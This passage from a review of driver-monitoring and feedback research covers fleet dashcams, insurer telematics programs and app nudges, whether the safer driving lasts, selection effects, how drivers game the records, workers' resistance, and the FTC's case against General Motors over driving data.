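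### Drivers who did not know about the recorder

A vendor plugged recorders into the pickups of an oilfield fleet in Colorado and Utah without telling the workers, so the baseline shows how they drove when they thought nobody was measuring. In nearly every other driving study, people know from the start that a device is recording them. After the baseline period, the employer told the workers about the recorders, and they got weekly scores and coaching for six weeks.

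The National Surface Transportation Safety Center for Excellence's *Evaluation of an In-vehicle Monitoring System* reports that speeding events fell by 60% and aggressive driving by 50% across 21 trucks. These reductions are larger than most in this field, possibly in part because the baseline was recorded without the drivers' knowledge, so the reductions include any effect of knowing they were monitored.

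The clean baseline does not show how large that effect was, because the workers learned of the recorder and began to receive scores and coaching as part of the same program. To separate these effects, the employer would have had to announce the recorder several weeks before giving any feedback. There was also no control group, so a change in the work or the weather could account for part of the fall.

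Andrew Miller, one of the Virginia Tech researchers, told Claims Journal that monitoring systems "weren't necessarily effective on their own" without some accountability. His view agrees with the NIOSH study's results, but the oilfield study could not test it.

The detailed records of three site workers also showed that their working day, including the commute, averaged 15.4 hours. A tired driver may brake earlier in response to a score, but coaching can't remove the danger of such long days because only the employer can shorten the shift.

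### Software without a supervisor

Choudhary, Shunko and colleagues (2022), in *Nudging Drivers to Safety*, tested feedback without a human coach. They randomly assigned 1,069 users of a driving app in India to a control group or to one of three kinds of notification, which compared the driver's score after a trip with their personal best, personal average or previous trip. The app encouraged drivers who had beaten the comparison score to keep improving, and the others to beat it next time.

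Comparisons with the personal best and the personal average each raised scores by about 18% of a standard deviation, enough to move a driver from the middle of the ranking to about the 57th percentile. Comparison with the previous trip had no such effect. Choudhary and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the comparison score varies. A personal average changes slowly and gives the driver a stable target, while the score for one trip may depend on traffic or the route. An online experiment with a task unrelated to driving supported this explanation.

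The best message also depended on the driver. Good drivers who seldom checked their feedback gained most from being compared with their personal best, and poor drivers who checked it often gained most from being compared with their personal average. The 2019 working-paper version of *Nudging Drivers to Safety* used machine learning to estimate the effect of giving each driver the most suitable comparison. The effect would grow by nearly 11%, from about 18% of a standard deviation to about 20%. Choosing a sensible comparison for everyone therefore mattered much more than tailoring it to each driver.

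This experiment shows that software can improve driving without a supervisor or a payment. The effects were measured while people were receiving the notifications, so they don't show how long the improvement lasts. The app's maker estimated that the better scores would add nearly 1.8 years to the average time between accidents, but that figure comes from a company's model rather than from accidents during the experiment. Choudhary and colleagues cite their earlier finding that plain feedback, without a target or encouragement, made driving slightly worse on average.

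Virginia Tech tested an automatic monitor without video in commercial trucks. The device alerted drivers to speeding or an unfastened belt and recorded a violation only if they failed to correct the problem in time. FMCSA's *Advanced System Testing Utilizing a Data Acquisition System on the Highways* (2016) reports that speeding violations fell by 37% and seat-belt violations by 56% from the baseline to the first two weeks of feedback. But the rate of safety-critical events, which included crashes and near-crashes, did not fall.

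How the device counted violations may help explain this. A driver who sped just as often, but slowed down whenever the alert came, would have fewer violations even though the alert was working only as a reminder.

Newer dashboard cameras with image recognition can alert a distracted driver directly, but Virginia Tech's recent tests focus on how well the cameras detect unsafe behaviour. *AI Dash Cam Performance Benchmark Testing* (2025) compared detection and driver alerts in cameras from Motive, Samsara and Lytx, and collected truck drivers' opinions of the cameras. *AI Dash Cam Performance Testing* measured the alerts from a Nauto camera on a closed track, by day and by night. Neither test measured whether months of alerts change how drivers behave.

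Accurate detection removes one obstacle to automated coaching, since drivers have little reason to heed a camera that is often wrong, but it doesn't guarantee that they will respond. Vendors have also automated the follow-up. An executive at eDriving, whose Mentor app monitors drivers for Amazon's delivery contractors, told Claims Journal that the app assigns training after risky driving and varies its messages so that they don't become monotonous. This description doesn't show whether the training works.

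### Advice or accountability

During the coaching period of the NIOSH study, drivers saw themselves on video, heard advice about behaviour that the light could not detect, and learned that their supervisor knew what they had done. The light alone provided none of these. The vendor also held calls every two weeks to keep supervisors engaged. The study therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the claim, sometimes drawn from it, that human coaches are better than software.

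A supervisor who gives friendly advice can usually also discipline the driver. Bell and colleagues did not know what rewards or penalties the companies attached to the recordings, and they did not hear the private conversations. The coaching may have worked by teaching drivers to notice their own mistakes, or mainly because drivers feared for their jobs.

The results from Carrier B offer some support for the second explanation. Its drivers got hardly any proper coaching, but they knew that managers had started to watch and to care about seat belts, and recorded belt violations dropped. Drivers also covered the camera, as one would expect from people trying to avoid punishment rather than to learn.

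Passengers can also hold drivers accountable. Choudhary and colleagues describe a field study in Kenya by Habyarimana and Jack (2015), who put stickers in buses encouraging passengers to speak up about reckless driving. Accident rates fell without sensors, scores or professional coaching. Passengers had an advantage over a weekly report because they could object while the driver was still speeding.

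Software's clearest advantage over supervisors may be speed. On average, 5.8 days passed between an event and the coaching session at Carrier A, and 10.1 days at Carrier B. In the later Virginia Tech study of seven fleets, coaching had more effect when it came within a week of the event, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. That comparison could mislead if managers who coach promptly also coach better, but there is reason to expect some benefit from speed because drivers remember recent events better.

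An experiment could separate the effects of advice and accountability by dividing drivers into four groups. Software would advise two groups, and trained coaches would advise the other two. In each pair, the supervisor would see one group's recordings but not the other's. If advice matters most, drivers should improve even when the supervisor sees nothing, but if accountability matters most, the groups whose recordings the supervisor sees should do better regardless of who gives the advice. The coaches would have to come from outside the company, because a driver's own supervisor can't give advice without knowing about the mistake.

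The lasting effect in the NIOSH study doesn't show whether drivers had learned to drive more safely or were still trying not to get in trouble, because the cameras kept running.

### Why employers rarely stop the feedback

A fleet has little reason to end its feedback program, whereas an insurer's rating period ends on a fixed date. In Virginia Tech's calculator, video monitoring and coaching cost $525 per vehicle plus $40 a month, and a crash with only property damage costs $43,124 on average. A manager who believes the system prevents even a few crashes won't turn off the feedback to find out whether drivers still need it. A withdrawal period makes even less commercial sense, because the fleet must keep paying for the recorder while the feedback is off.

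Such tests therefore depend largely on public money. FMCSA commissioned one in which about 200 trucks and buses from four companies carried recorders for 18 to 24 months, and budgeted $848,000 for it in fiscal year 2013. Overdrive's *FMCSA plans driver EOBR study* describes a plan with baseline, intervention and withdrawal periods, and FMCSA's *Onboard Monitoring System Field Operational Test* includes the research question of whether better driving "remain[s] improved over time". In March 2016, ten months after data collection ended, the project page still listed the final report as under review and gave no results.

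Employers nevertheless have a practical reason to want to know how long the effect of coaching lasts, because coaching often lapses even when the cameras stay on. Managers in the DriveCam evaluation found coaching moderately time-consuming, and at one site in the NIOSH study supervisors missed almost half of the drivers they should have coached. A busy supervisor can safely concentrate on new employees and recent serious events if the effect of a session lasts for months, but if it fades within weeks, the fleet needs either more supervisors or software to take over the routine reminders.

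## Evidence from insurers' own records

Insurers have years of records on millions of customers. These include the crashes the insurers paid for, which most of the trials and fleet studies were too small to measure. In the most detailed study of such records, drivers made about 30% fewer claims while a monitoring device was in the car than after it was removed. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have ended with the monitoring, whereas drivers in several trials kept most of their improvement.

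Insurers' records are also harder to interpret than trial data. Customers choose whether to join a monitoring program, so those who join may have been safer drivers all along. The device records driving only while it is in the car, so insurers have no driving data from before a customer joins, after the device is removed, or for customers who never join. They have claims records for every customer, but only from the day the policy starts, and the average customer in the study makes one liability claim in ten years.

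### Claims during and after monitoring

Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, studied more than a million drivers in 22 US states from 2012 to 2016. The drivers' insurer, which the paper does not name, let new customers plug a device into their cars during their first six-month insurance period. The device recorded mileage, night driving, high speeds and harsh braking, and beeped when the driver did something that lowered their score. The insurer then set a discount, averaging about 7%, that continued at later renewals. Driving after the device was removed did not affect the discount.

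The researchers counted liability claims, which arise when a customer is at least partly at fault in a crash that harms someone else. Customers can't easily hide such a crash from the insurer, because the other person wants to be paid.

Their regression implies the following averages, before any adjustment for differences between customers:

| Claims per 1,000 customers in six months | First period | Next two periods | Change |
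|---|---|---|---|
| Unmonitored customers | 45 | 44 | −1 |
| Monitored customers | 32 | 39 | +7 |
| Difference | 13 | 5 | −8 |

If the monitored customers had followed the same trend as the others, their claims would have fallen by 1 per 1,000. They rose by 7 instead, so the end of monitoring seems to have added 8 per 1,000. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. After adjusting for the driver, the car, the location and past violations, Jin and Vasserman estimate an increase of 9.

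Monitored customers made about 39 claims per 1,000 after monitoring ended, so 9 fewer per 1,000 is a 23% reduction. The device was in use for an average of 142 days of the first period. Scaling the reduction up to a fully monitored period gives 29.5%, which is the source of the 30% figure. This scaling assumes that the effect ends on the day monitoring ends.

In the same data, monitoring accounts for 64% of the gap between the two groups. In the first period, monitored customers made 14 fewer claims per 1,000 than similar unmonitored customers. Nine of those 14 disappeared when monitoring ended, and Jin and Vasserman attribute the other five to selection.

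The method works only if the two groups' claims would otherwise have moved in parallel. The researchers could not check this for the period before monitoring, because the customers were new, so they checked later periods and found no further difference in trend. They also considered whether crashes made people quit the program, which would make those who finished look too safe. About 27% of those who started did not finish, but only 13 of the more than 10,000 claims by monitored customers came within a week of the customer dropping out.

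Temporary circumstances are harder to rule out. A customer who expects to drive little over the next few months has a good reason to accept monitoring now. That customer's claims would rise later even if monitoring had changed nothing, and a check of later periods would not reveal that temporary circumstances had kept the earlier claims low. Customers may also have driven less, or less often at night, to earn a better discount. In that case the program did reduce claims, but partly because people drove less.

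### A lasting improvement would look like selection

NBER's *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* (2021), a summary of the study, describes the 30% as a comparison between people's driving while monitored and their driving afterwards, rather than before. If some customers learned to drive more safely and stayed safer, their later claims would be lower too, and the method would miss that part of the improvement.

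Let *S* be the number of claims by which monitored customers would have been below the others without any program, *L* the lasting reduction due to the program, and *T* the reduction that ends with monitoring. Then

$$\text{gap during monitoring} = S + L + T$$

$$\text{gap afterwards} = S + L$$

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves only *T*, which is 9 claims per 1,000. The remaining gap of 5 is the sum of *S* and *L*, and claims alone can't show how much of it is each. The table shows how the persistence ratio, here *L* / (*L* + *T*), changes with different splits.

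| Monitored customers' claims without the program, compared with others | Lasting reduction | Full reduction during monitoring | Persistence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 fewer | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 2.5 fewer | 2.5 | 11.5 | 0.2 |
| The same | 5 | 14 | 0.4 |
| 5 more | 10 | 19 | 0.5 |
| 31 more | 36 | 45 | 0.8 |

Jin and Vasserman's interpretation corresponds to the first row, in which selection explains the whole remaining gap and none of the effect lasts. If the customers who joined were no safer than the others, the third row applies. Monitoring would then have cut claims by about 38% in a fully monitored period, so the 30% would be an underestimate. Slightly more than a third of the effect would have lasted.

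For 80% of the effect to last, the customers who joined would normally have to make about 70% more claims than others with similar records. This is very unlikely, because safe drivers have the most to gain from a discount based on their driving. The study is therefore good evidence against a persistence ratio near 1 for claims, provided that changed circumstances did not cause the rise after monitoring. It doesn't rule out that some of the effect lasted.

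Jin and Vasserman acknowledge that learning would make selection look larger than it is. They used drivers' earlier speeding violations to test for learning and could not reject the hypothesis that there was none. This result is also compatible with a modest amount of learning.

The monitoring scores are sometimes better evidence of selection than the claims gap, but they measure how monitored drivers differ from one another. In the period after monitoring, drivers with the best scores made about 60% fewer claims than unmonitored customers, while those with the worst made about 40% more. The device clearly picked up stable differences between drivers, but this does not show that those who joined were safer on average before they had it.

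### Better braking within a week

Sensor readings show how people's driving changed while the device was in the car. Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu (2017), in *Sensor Data, Privacy, and Behavioral Tracking*, analysed daily readings from another program. It monitored new customers for up to 26 weeks and then gave them a permanent discount, averaging 12%. About 30% of 135,540 customers in 15 states joined.

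The researchers compared each driver with their own first week. By week 26, drivers braked hard 0.61 fewer times a day. The abstract gives the reduction as 21%, but the paper's first-week averages of roughly 4 to 5.5 hard brakes a day would make it 11% to 15%. Daily mileage averaged 27 miles and was about 0.6 miles higher by the end, but the increase was not statistically significant.

The average driver's daily score started at about 62 and rose by 4.6 points over the 26 weeks, with 2.6 of those points gained by the second week. Habits form more slowly than this in most studies, so the early gain probably came from drivers making an effort or responding to something they had just learned. Drivers improved more in states with no-fault insurance, where premiums are typically higher, so a percentage discount is worth more. Money therefore seems to have been part of the motive, although those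 states may differ in other ways.

Drivers kept their improvement through the end of the 26 weeks. But the device was still beeping and the discount was still at stake, so this result doesn't show whether the improvement would last without them.

The first week is also a poor baseline, because the device was already in the car. Drivers who became more careful or dropped unnecessary trips on the first day would show no later change, so the study may miss a large part of the effect. It also has no comparison group for braking, since customers outside the program had no sensor. The published version, *Sensor Data and Behavioral Tracking*, refers more cautiously to a "relationship" between monitoring and changes in driving.

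### A vendor's study of app use

Pinals, Kerin and colleagues at Cambridge Mobile Telematics, which sells the phone apps that many insurers use, studied whether drivers who open the app more often improve more. Their paper, *Motivating Safer Driving with Telematics*, compares the first and third months of 100,000 randomly selected US users.

Among drivers with low scores in the first month, those who opened the app at least 20 times in the third month had cut their phone use by 20%, hard braking by 9% and speeding by 27%. Those who never opened it used their phones more than before. The company concludes that engagement plays a "crucial role" in safer driving.

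But the frequent users were already much safer at the start. Their median phone use in the first month was 29 seconds per hour of driving, compared with 101 seconds among those who never opened the app in the third month. A 20% reduction from 29 seconds is about 6 seconds, while the initial gap between the groups was 72 seconds. The difference between the groups therefore reflects the kind of person who checks the app far more than any change between the two months.

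The company also measured engagement in the third month, at the same time as the improved driving. A driver who has decided to be more careful may open the app to see the score go up, in which case the better driving came first. To find out whether opening the app improves driving, the company would have to encourage a random half of its users to open it and compare the driving of everyone in the two halves.

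Pinals and colleagues predict that injury claims would fall by 5.5% if other drivers improved as much as the low-scoring frequent users did. They state in a footnote that this forecast treats the whole statistical link between risky driving and claims as causal. The forecast also assumes that people who ignore the app would respond to it like those who check it almost every day. The study has no data from before or after the program, so it can't show whether any improvement lasts.

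### Fatal crashes after insurers launched programs

Statewide crash statistics avoid the problem of comparing people who join with people who don't. Five large US insurers launched their programs in different states in different years. Reimers and Shiller (2018), in *Welfare Implications of Proprietary Data Collection*, used this variation to compare changes in the number of vehicles in fatal crashes from 1994 to 2014.

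Each additional insurer with a program was associated with a 1.6% fall. The average state had 2.88 programs in 2014, which gives a total fall of about 4.6%. Surveys at the time found that about 9% of drivers were enrolled, so Reimers and Shiller divide 4.6 by 9 and conclude that enrolled drivers cut their risk of a fatal crash by about half.

The researchers also tried to separate the programs' effects from those of other changes in the same state. Better street lighting in Alabama, for example, would prevent crashes there but not crashes in Texas involving cars from Alabama. They used such out-of-state crashes to help control for local road safety and still found a reduction in the first few years.

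However, the size of the effect is hard to believe. Many of the enrolled drivers had already returned their devices. In an earlier version of the paper, *Proprietary Data, Competition, and Consumer Effort* (2018), Reimers and Shiller report that Progressive typically monitored people for only about 30 days. Jin and Vasserman cite an estimate that monitoring covered less than 4% of the market in 2014. Even if the monitored drivers had no fatal crashes at all, the total would fall by only about 4%, unless their careful driving also kept many other vehicles out of crashes. A lasting effect on former participants could help explain the size of the effect, but Reimers and Shiller argue that the effect did not last.

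They conclude that monitoring encourages effort rather than lasting habits, because the reduction in crashes was largest in the first few years after a launch and small and statistically insignificant after more than three. But a state's crash total doesn't show how individual drivers' behaviour changes. If the same number of new customers joined every year, drove carefully for six months and then relapsed, the reduction would stay the same each year. Enrolment was growing at the time, so under this pattern the reduction should have grown too.

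The launch dates are also in dispute. Jin and Vasserman write that the published version, *The Impacts of Telematics on Competition and Consumer Behavior in Insurance* (2019), places the launch of the program they studied up to four years too early in some states, which they attribute to trials and development work before the full launch. Reimers and Shiller got some of their dates from the insurers, so the two teams may disagree about what counts as a launch. Still, an error of this size would make it impossible to tell the first three years of a program from the years that followed. The state figures therefore add little to the evidence on whether safer driving lasts.

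### Why claims returned but better braking lasted

The remaining conflict is between Jin and Vasserman's claims data, which suggest a persistence ratio between 0 and 0.4, and the AAA Foundation trial, in which the ratios averaged about 0.8 for hard braking and 1.0 for rapid acceleration.

The trial followed drivers for only six weeks after the feedback stopped, while Jin and Vasserman followed theirs for a year, so the effect may have faded slowly. If it halved every nine weeks, it would average 80% of its original size over six weeks but about a quarter over a year, which fits both studies.

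Yet an effect that fades this slowly would still average about 40% of its original size in the first six months and 6% in the next six. Monitored customers' claims should therefore have risen between those periods, by roughly three or four per 1,000 relative to other customers. Jin and Vasserman instead found a fall of about one per 1,000, with a standard error of about one. Most of the relapse must have happened sooner, but if it happened within a few weeks, more of it should have appeared in the trial.

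A more likely explanation is that the insurer's customers no longer had a recorder in the car. In the AAA Foundation trial and the other main studies in which safer driving lasted, the recorder stayed on. A recorder can't be enough by itself, because it also stayed on after the 2019 Snapshot program, and most of that program's effect disappeared. But it may still give drivers a reason to keep doing what they learned.

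The two programs also rewarded different behaviour. The insurer's device counted mileage and night driving, while the trial scored only speeding, braking, acceleration and phone use. Someone who stays home on Saturday night to earn a discount will probably go out again once the discount is settled, but braking earlier takes almost no effort to keep up. If the insurer's customers both drove less at night and braked earlier during monitoring, their claims could rise afterward even though they still braked gently. Soleymanian and colleagues found no fall in mileage during monitoring, which counts somewhat against this explanation, but they did not report night driving.

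The insurer's reward was also larger than the trial's. A 7% discount on the average premium is worth about $44 every six months for as long as the customer stays, whereas participants in the trial earned less than $3 by driving better. A larger reward can persuade people to make changes they would not otherwise choose, and these are the changes they are most likely to abandon.

The type of feedback may also matter. If the device's beeps worked only as reminders, their effect would have ended when the driver unplugged it. The trial's weekly texts, by contrast, could help only drivers who remembered them on later trips. But none of these studies compared the two kinds of feedback, and the plug-in program also sent messages and showed drivers their trips online.

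Finally, gentler braking does not necessarily mean fewer crashes, especially as the trial did not reduce phone use. The trial's lasting improvement in braking is therefore consistent with no lasting reduction in claims.

An insurer could test the most important of these explanations by dividing customers at random at the end of their monitoring period. Half would return the device, and the other half would keep it for another six months with no beeps, no scores and no effect on their price. If the recording alone sustains safer driving, the second group should make fewer claims than the first.

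If keeping the recorder preserved the whole difference that Jin and Vasserman found, between 39 and 30 claims per 1,000, the insurer would need only about 6,400 customers in each group to detect it. Many customers dislike being monitored and some would refuse, so the insurer would have to ask for consent before dividing them into groups and might have to pay both groups equally. If the two groups made the same number of claims, the continued recording in the trials would be less likely to explain their lasting effects.

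## Who joins, who responds and who resists

Most of what researchers know about private drivers comes from the minority who agree to have their driving recorded. Age, sex and income seem to make little difference to how much these drivers improve, but the heaviest phone users in the 2019 Snapshot trial did not measurably change. Resistance is most visible at work, where drivers can't simply refuse monitoring.

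### One invited customer in ten

According to Ebert and colleagues, Progressive invited 17,633 customers to the 2019 trial and 2,020 (11%) enrolled. In 2021, 1,670 of 20,795 (8%) enrolled. Delgado and colleagues give slightly different counts for 2019, with 2,109 people randomised, which would make the rate 12%. All the invited customers had already accepted Snapshot's monitoring, and both trials paid $20 for completing two surveys. If one driver in five has a usage-based policy and one in ten of those would join a trial, people who would join make up about 2% of drivers.

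| | Joined in 2019 | Did not join in 2019 | Joined in 2021 | Did not join in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 67.9% | 57.2% | 66.4% | 58.7% |
| College degree | 37.1% | 29.5% | – | – |
| At least some college | – | – | 69.3% | 58.5% |
| Average age | 33.3 | 32.4 | 32.7 | 32.8 |
| Handheld phone use, minutes per hour | – | – | 7.0 | 7.4 |

The last column includes about 3,000 eligible customers whom Progressive never emailed, so it understates the contrast with people who turned the offer down.

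A surplus of women among the volunteers matters little if women and men respond alike. Differences in motivation are harder to adjust for, and Delgado and colleagues warn that their volunteers may have been more willing to change than typical customers. The most effective program in 2019 cut participants' phone use by 56 seconds per hour. If Progressive had sent it to every customer on its list and only the volunteers had reduced their phone use, the average reduction would have been about 6 seconds per hour. Making the program standard would probably have an effect between 6 and 56 seconds per hour.

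Other trials attracted different people. About 90% of participants in the AAA Foundation trial had at least some college education, and half were women. Ebert and colleagues compare this with an earlier study of usage-based insurance customers, in which 59% had at least some college education and 59% were women. In New South Wales, 2,353 young people applied to join the State Insurance Regulatory Authority's trial. The regulator invited 1,485 of them, 989 completed the first survey, and 818 had a device installed in the car.

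### What monitoring costs the customer

Jin and Vasserman modelled how customers choose between insurance policies, given the prices, the likely discounts and the risk of a crash. Those factors alone could not explain why so few people accepted monitoring. The average customer behaved as if accepting monitoring cost $93. The average discount was about $44 every six months, so it would take about a year to make up for that amount, not counting the extra discount for signing up.

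The $93 reflects the loss of privacy, the effort of driving more carefully and the bother of making another decision, and the model doesn't separate the three. The average customer also passed up $284 a year by not taking better offers from other insurers, so some of the reluctance may have little to do with monitoring.

Safer drivers disliked monitoring less. They have less to change and less to fear from a score, so a voluntary program tends to attract the people who need it least. The trials could overstate the average effect on other drivers if volunteers are unusually willing to improve, or understate it if they have less room to improve.

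Insurers can reply that customers gain from the arrangement. Jin and Vasserman estimate that the program left customers and the insurer better off by a combined $13.30 per customer a year, and that 64% of the gain came from safer driving during monitoring.

Young drivers in New South Wales also seemed relaxed about their data. Only 17% listed privacy, tracking or disclosure as a concern, and 92% said they would not mind an insurer seeing their data in return for a discount. But 53% said they were unlikely to buy a device themselves, while 77% would probably use one that the government or an insurer gave them. Three-quarters favoured a compulsory device for all drivers. However, the participants had already volunteered, and the drivers with the strongest objections had presumably stayed away, so the survey is weak evidence of how the public would respond to a compulsory device.

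### Similar gains, with an uncertain rural exception

Ebert and colleagues checked whether twelve characteristics changed the effect of the AAA Foundation program: age, sex, race and ethnicity, income, education, place of residence, preference for immediate rewards, and five personality traits. Only place of residence significantly changed the effect on the overall safety score (P = 0.011). Standard feedback and assigned goals helped rural drivers less than urban and suburban drivers, during the program and afterwards.

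That result is fragile. Even if none of the twelve characteristics mattered, there would be about a 12% chance that at least one produced a P value this low, assuming the tests were independent. Each group had only about 45 rural drivers, so estimates for them were nearly three times as uncertain as estimates for a whole group. By chance, rural drivers in the treated groups also tended to drive more safely at baseline than those in the control group, which left them less room to improve.

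The trial may have missed other differences between groups. Splitting a sample in half makes each half's estimate about 1.4 times as uncertain as the estimate for the whole sample, and the difference between the halves twice as uncertain. A trial therefore needs four times as many people to detect a gap between men's and women's gains as to detect an average gain of the same size. The problem is worse for smaller groups. The trial had 38 drivers over 70, and Ebert and colleagues suspect from the averages that feedback may work less well at that age, but they would need many more drivers to find out.

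In New South Wales, the difference between the treated and control groups was largest among men with a P1 licence, the first stage of provisional licensing, and smaller among women. Newly licensed men may have had more speeding and hard braking to cut. The result could also be partly due to chance, since a trial of several hundred drivers leaves few in each combination of sex and licence. It doesn't contradict the American finding, because participants in the AAA Foundation trial were 40 years old on average.

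Even if feedback helped all participants equally, these programs would not be equally good for everyone. Ebert and colleagues point out that a group with riskier recorded driving would still pay more for insurance, and that a group whose members seldom enrol would miss the safety benefit. Some scored behaviour is also hard to change. A nurse who works nights, for example, can't avoid the late driving that some insurers penalise.

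### Two dashboards out of thirteen

Drivers in the AAA Foundation trial who opened their weekly dashboard more often improved more in overall safety, speeding and hard braking, though not in phone use. Ebert and colleagues used a low threshold for engagement, counting drivers as engaged if they opened at least the median of two dashboards out of thirteen (15.4%).

Looking at two dashboards is very unlikely to have retrained anyone. As with the insurance apps, people who had already decided to drive better may have been more curious about their scores. The control group had no dashboard, so the researchers can't identify the control drivers who would have opened one and compare them with the treated drivers who did.

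Random assignment provides a slightly better test. The two groups with weekly goals had a dashboard with a picture of a car that gained or lost upgrades, such as massage seats. They opened it in 26% and 25% of weeks, compared with 19% for drivers with standard feedback. Their average safety score was only 0.6 points higher, which could be due to chance. This is only weak evidence against a large effect of opening the dashboard, because these drivers opened an average of less than one extra dashboard each, and the goals themselves may have affected their scores.

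Setting goals every week, a more demanding form of engagement, was an even weaker predictor of improvement. About two-thirds of the drivers who chose their own goals had both a behaviour and a target set every week. These drivers improved more than the others on the speed score but not on overall safety.

### The heaviest phone users

In the study by Delgado and colleagues, the clearest changes came from the quarter of drivers just below the heaviest phone users. The larger weekly payments, of up to $100 in all, also worked for this group, cutting phone use by 108 seconds per hour (95% interval 31 to 184). The researchers had expected the heaviest users to improve most, because they had the most to cut.

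Based on their share of all handheld use, drivers in the heaviest quarter use a handheld phone for an average of about 13 minutes per hour of driving. If they cut this by 15%, total handheld use would fall by more than if the lightest quarter stopped entirely.

According to Otto, the researchers concluded that the 2019 goals may have discouraged the heaviest users. The 2021 trial's personal goals were much gentler at the start. Someone who began at 13 minutes would have had a first target of about 12, a cut of 9%. Later targets were still demanding, but 39% of drivers in the prize group met enough of their goals to reach the top level. The larger average effect in 2021 is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the heaviest users were among those who changed.

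An insurer without a control group could easily miss a failure of this kind. Drivers with very high phone use in one month have often had an unusual month, and many will use the phone less the next month whatever the insurer does. This effect, called regression to the mean, makes the worst drivers in any program look as if they are responding well.

### Improving the record instead of the driving

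Paying people for recorded behaviour also rewards them for changing the record. The AAA Foundation trial first paid $15 for installing the app. The researchers later required at least four drives in the first week to stop people from collecting the payment several times with temporary phone numbers. The trial also paid $5 a week, at first just for keeping the app enabled. The researchers later required a recorded drive to discourage non-drivers from taking part.

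The 2021 Snapshot trial left drivers off the weekly leaderboard if they had driven for less than an hour, so nobody could win with one short trip. In the points game, however, a week without driving counted as meeting the goal.

Drivers can hide phone use more subtly by relabelling a bad drive as a passenger trip, but this doesn't explain Delgado and colleagues' results. The same three programs still reduced phone use significantly when the analysis counted only the app's original labels. Participants in the AAA Foundation trial could also change labels, but their recorded phone use did not fall, which suggests that few of them did so to hide it.

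Drivers can also keep trips from being recorded. The device in New South Wales stored a trip only if the driver's phone was in range, with Bluetooth on and the app signed in. If a driver left Bluetooth off for one trip in ten, and harsh events were three times as common on those trips, the recorded rate would fall by 17% with no change in driving. That is about as much as hard braking fell in the AAA Foundation trial. An insurer or employer could check for this by comparing the recorded distance with the odometer.

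### Drivers who can't decline

People who volunteer for a paid trial rarely object to it. In the AAA Foundation trial, 91% of those surveyed said they would like to continue. But the figure was 93% in the control group, which had received no feedback, so the answers may reflect the $5 weekly payment more than a liking for scores. In the 2021 Snapshot trial, about 5% of drivers in the three groups with frequent texts opted out of them, compared with less than 1% in the other two groups. Adding the game and prizes to the habit tips hardly changed the opt-out rate.

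Employees have fewer ways to avoid monitoring. Karen Levy, a sociologist and legal scholar at Cornell University, spent about a decade studying American long-haul truckers. Her book *Data Driven* (2022) describes the introduction of electronic logging devices, which record driving hours automatically. Since December 2017, federal rules have required most long-haul drivers to use them in place of paper logbooks, which were easy to falsify. Many truckers saw the devices as an insult to their judgment. Some who didn't have one put an electronic-log sticker on their truck anyway, hoping inspectors would wave them through.

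Levy's main criticism is that the devices police tired drivers without removing the reasons they drive tired. Trucking companies commonly pay by the mile, and drivers may wait for hours at a loading dock for little or no money. A driver who has lost time at the dock and can no longer falsify the log still has to drive the same distance.

*Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring* (Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller, 2021) found that truckers broke the limits on working hours less often after the United States began enforcing its electronic logging device rule, but crashes did not measurably fall. Drivers at small carriers were cited more often for unsafe driving, such as speeding. Some drivers seem to have made up the lost time in ways the devices did not measure.

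Delivery drivers have similar complaints about cameras with image recognition. In *Amazon's AI Cameras Are Punishing Drivers for Mistakes They Didn't Make* (2021), the technology site Motherboard reported that cameras in Amazon's delivery vans had penalised drivers for looking at a side mirror or being cut off by another car. The resulting scores could affect their bonuses. Amazon replied that accidents had fallen by 48% and distracted driving by 75% since it began testing the cameras. Without comparable vans that had no camera, nobody can tell how much of either fall the cameras caused, and the distraction figure presumably depends on the same detection that drivers disputed. Accidents are a better measure, and if the cameras caused a fall close to 48%, that would be a strong argument for them despite their mistakes.

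Managers sometimes evade monitoring too. Motherboard reported in 2021 that some of Amazon's delivery contractors had told drivers to switch off the Mentor safety app partway through a shift so they could finish their routes faster. The effects of coaching are unlikely to last if a supervisor rewards the opposite behaviour.

*A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2023) combined 94 samples with more than 23,000 workers. It found a small increase in stress and no evidence that monitoring improved performance on average. The studies covered many kinds of work, so the average doesn't rule out benefits from a well-run driving program, such as the coaching in the NIOSH study.

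Some complaints are about the device's design. The warning light in New South Wales began to change colour at 1 km/h over the speed limit and at a braking force of 0.2 g, well below the 0.30 g that counted as a hard brake in the AAA Foundation trial. A light that reacts to such ordinary driving gives drivers many reasons to look at it, and then to ignore it. The regulator recommends adjusting the brightness to reduce distraction and finding ways to avoid "feedback fatigue".

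### Consent and the General Motors case

Insurance customers can refuse monitoring, but they are less free to do so if refusing raises their premiums. If the safest drivers accept and get a discount, those who refuse are riskier on average, and the insurer has a reason to charge them more. The next-safest drivers then have a reason to accept, and so on until only the riskiest drivers refuse, a process economists call unravelling. Jin and Vasserman found that this had not happened at the insurer they studied, partly because customers disliked monitoring and partly because competitors would have taken any customers it surcharged. If most insurers required monitoring for their best prices, competition would offer much less protection to people who refuse.

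Consent also requires that people know where their data will go. General Motors, which later worked with the Penn researchers on the seat-belt trial, offered a feedback feature called Smart Driver through its OnStar service. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that GM used a misleading enrolment process, presented the feature as a way for drivers to assess their own habits, and sold their driving and location data without adequate consent. The buyers included consumer reporting agencies, which supply reports on individuals to lenders and insurers. Some drivers faced higher premiums because of a feature they may have thought was only for their own use, or did not know they had.

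GM closed Smart Driver in 2024 and ended its arrangements with the data brokers LexisNexis and Verisk. The company said it had created the feature to promote safer driving. The FTC announced a proposed settlement with GM in January 2025 and made the order final in January 2026. For five years, GM may not give drivers' location or behaviour data to consumer reporting agencies. For 20 years, it must get customers' express consent before collecting or sharing data from their cars, with exceptions such as emergencies, and must let them obtain and delete their data.

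The New South Wales trial shows that a feedback program can work with much tighter limits on personal data. The regulator removed names and addresses before analysing the data, deleted participants' personal details when the trial ended, and had the state's privacy commission review the plan beforehand. It also required participants who shared a car to tell the other drivers about the device, because it would record their driving too.

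## Long follow-ups of feedback outside driving

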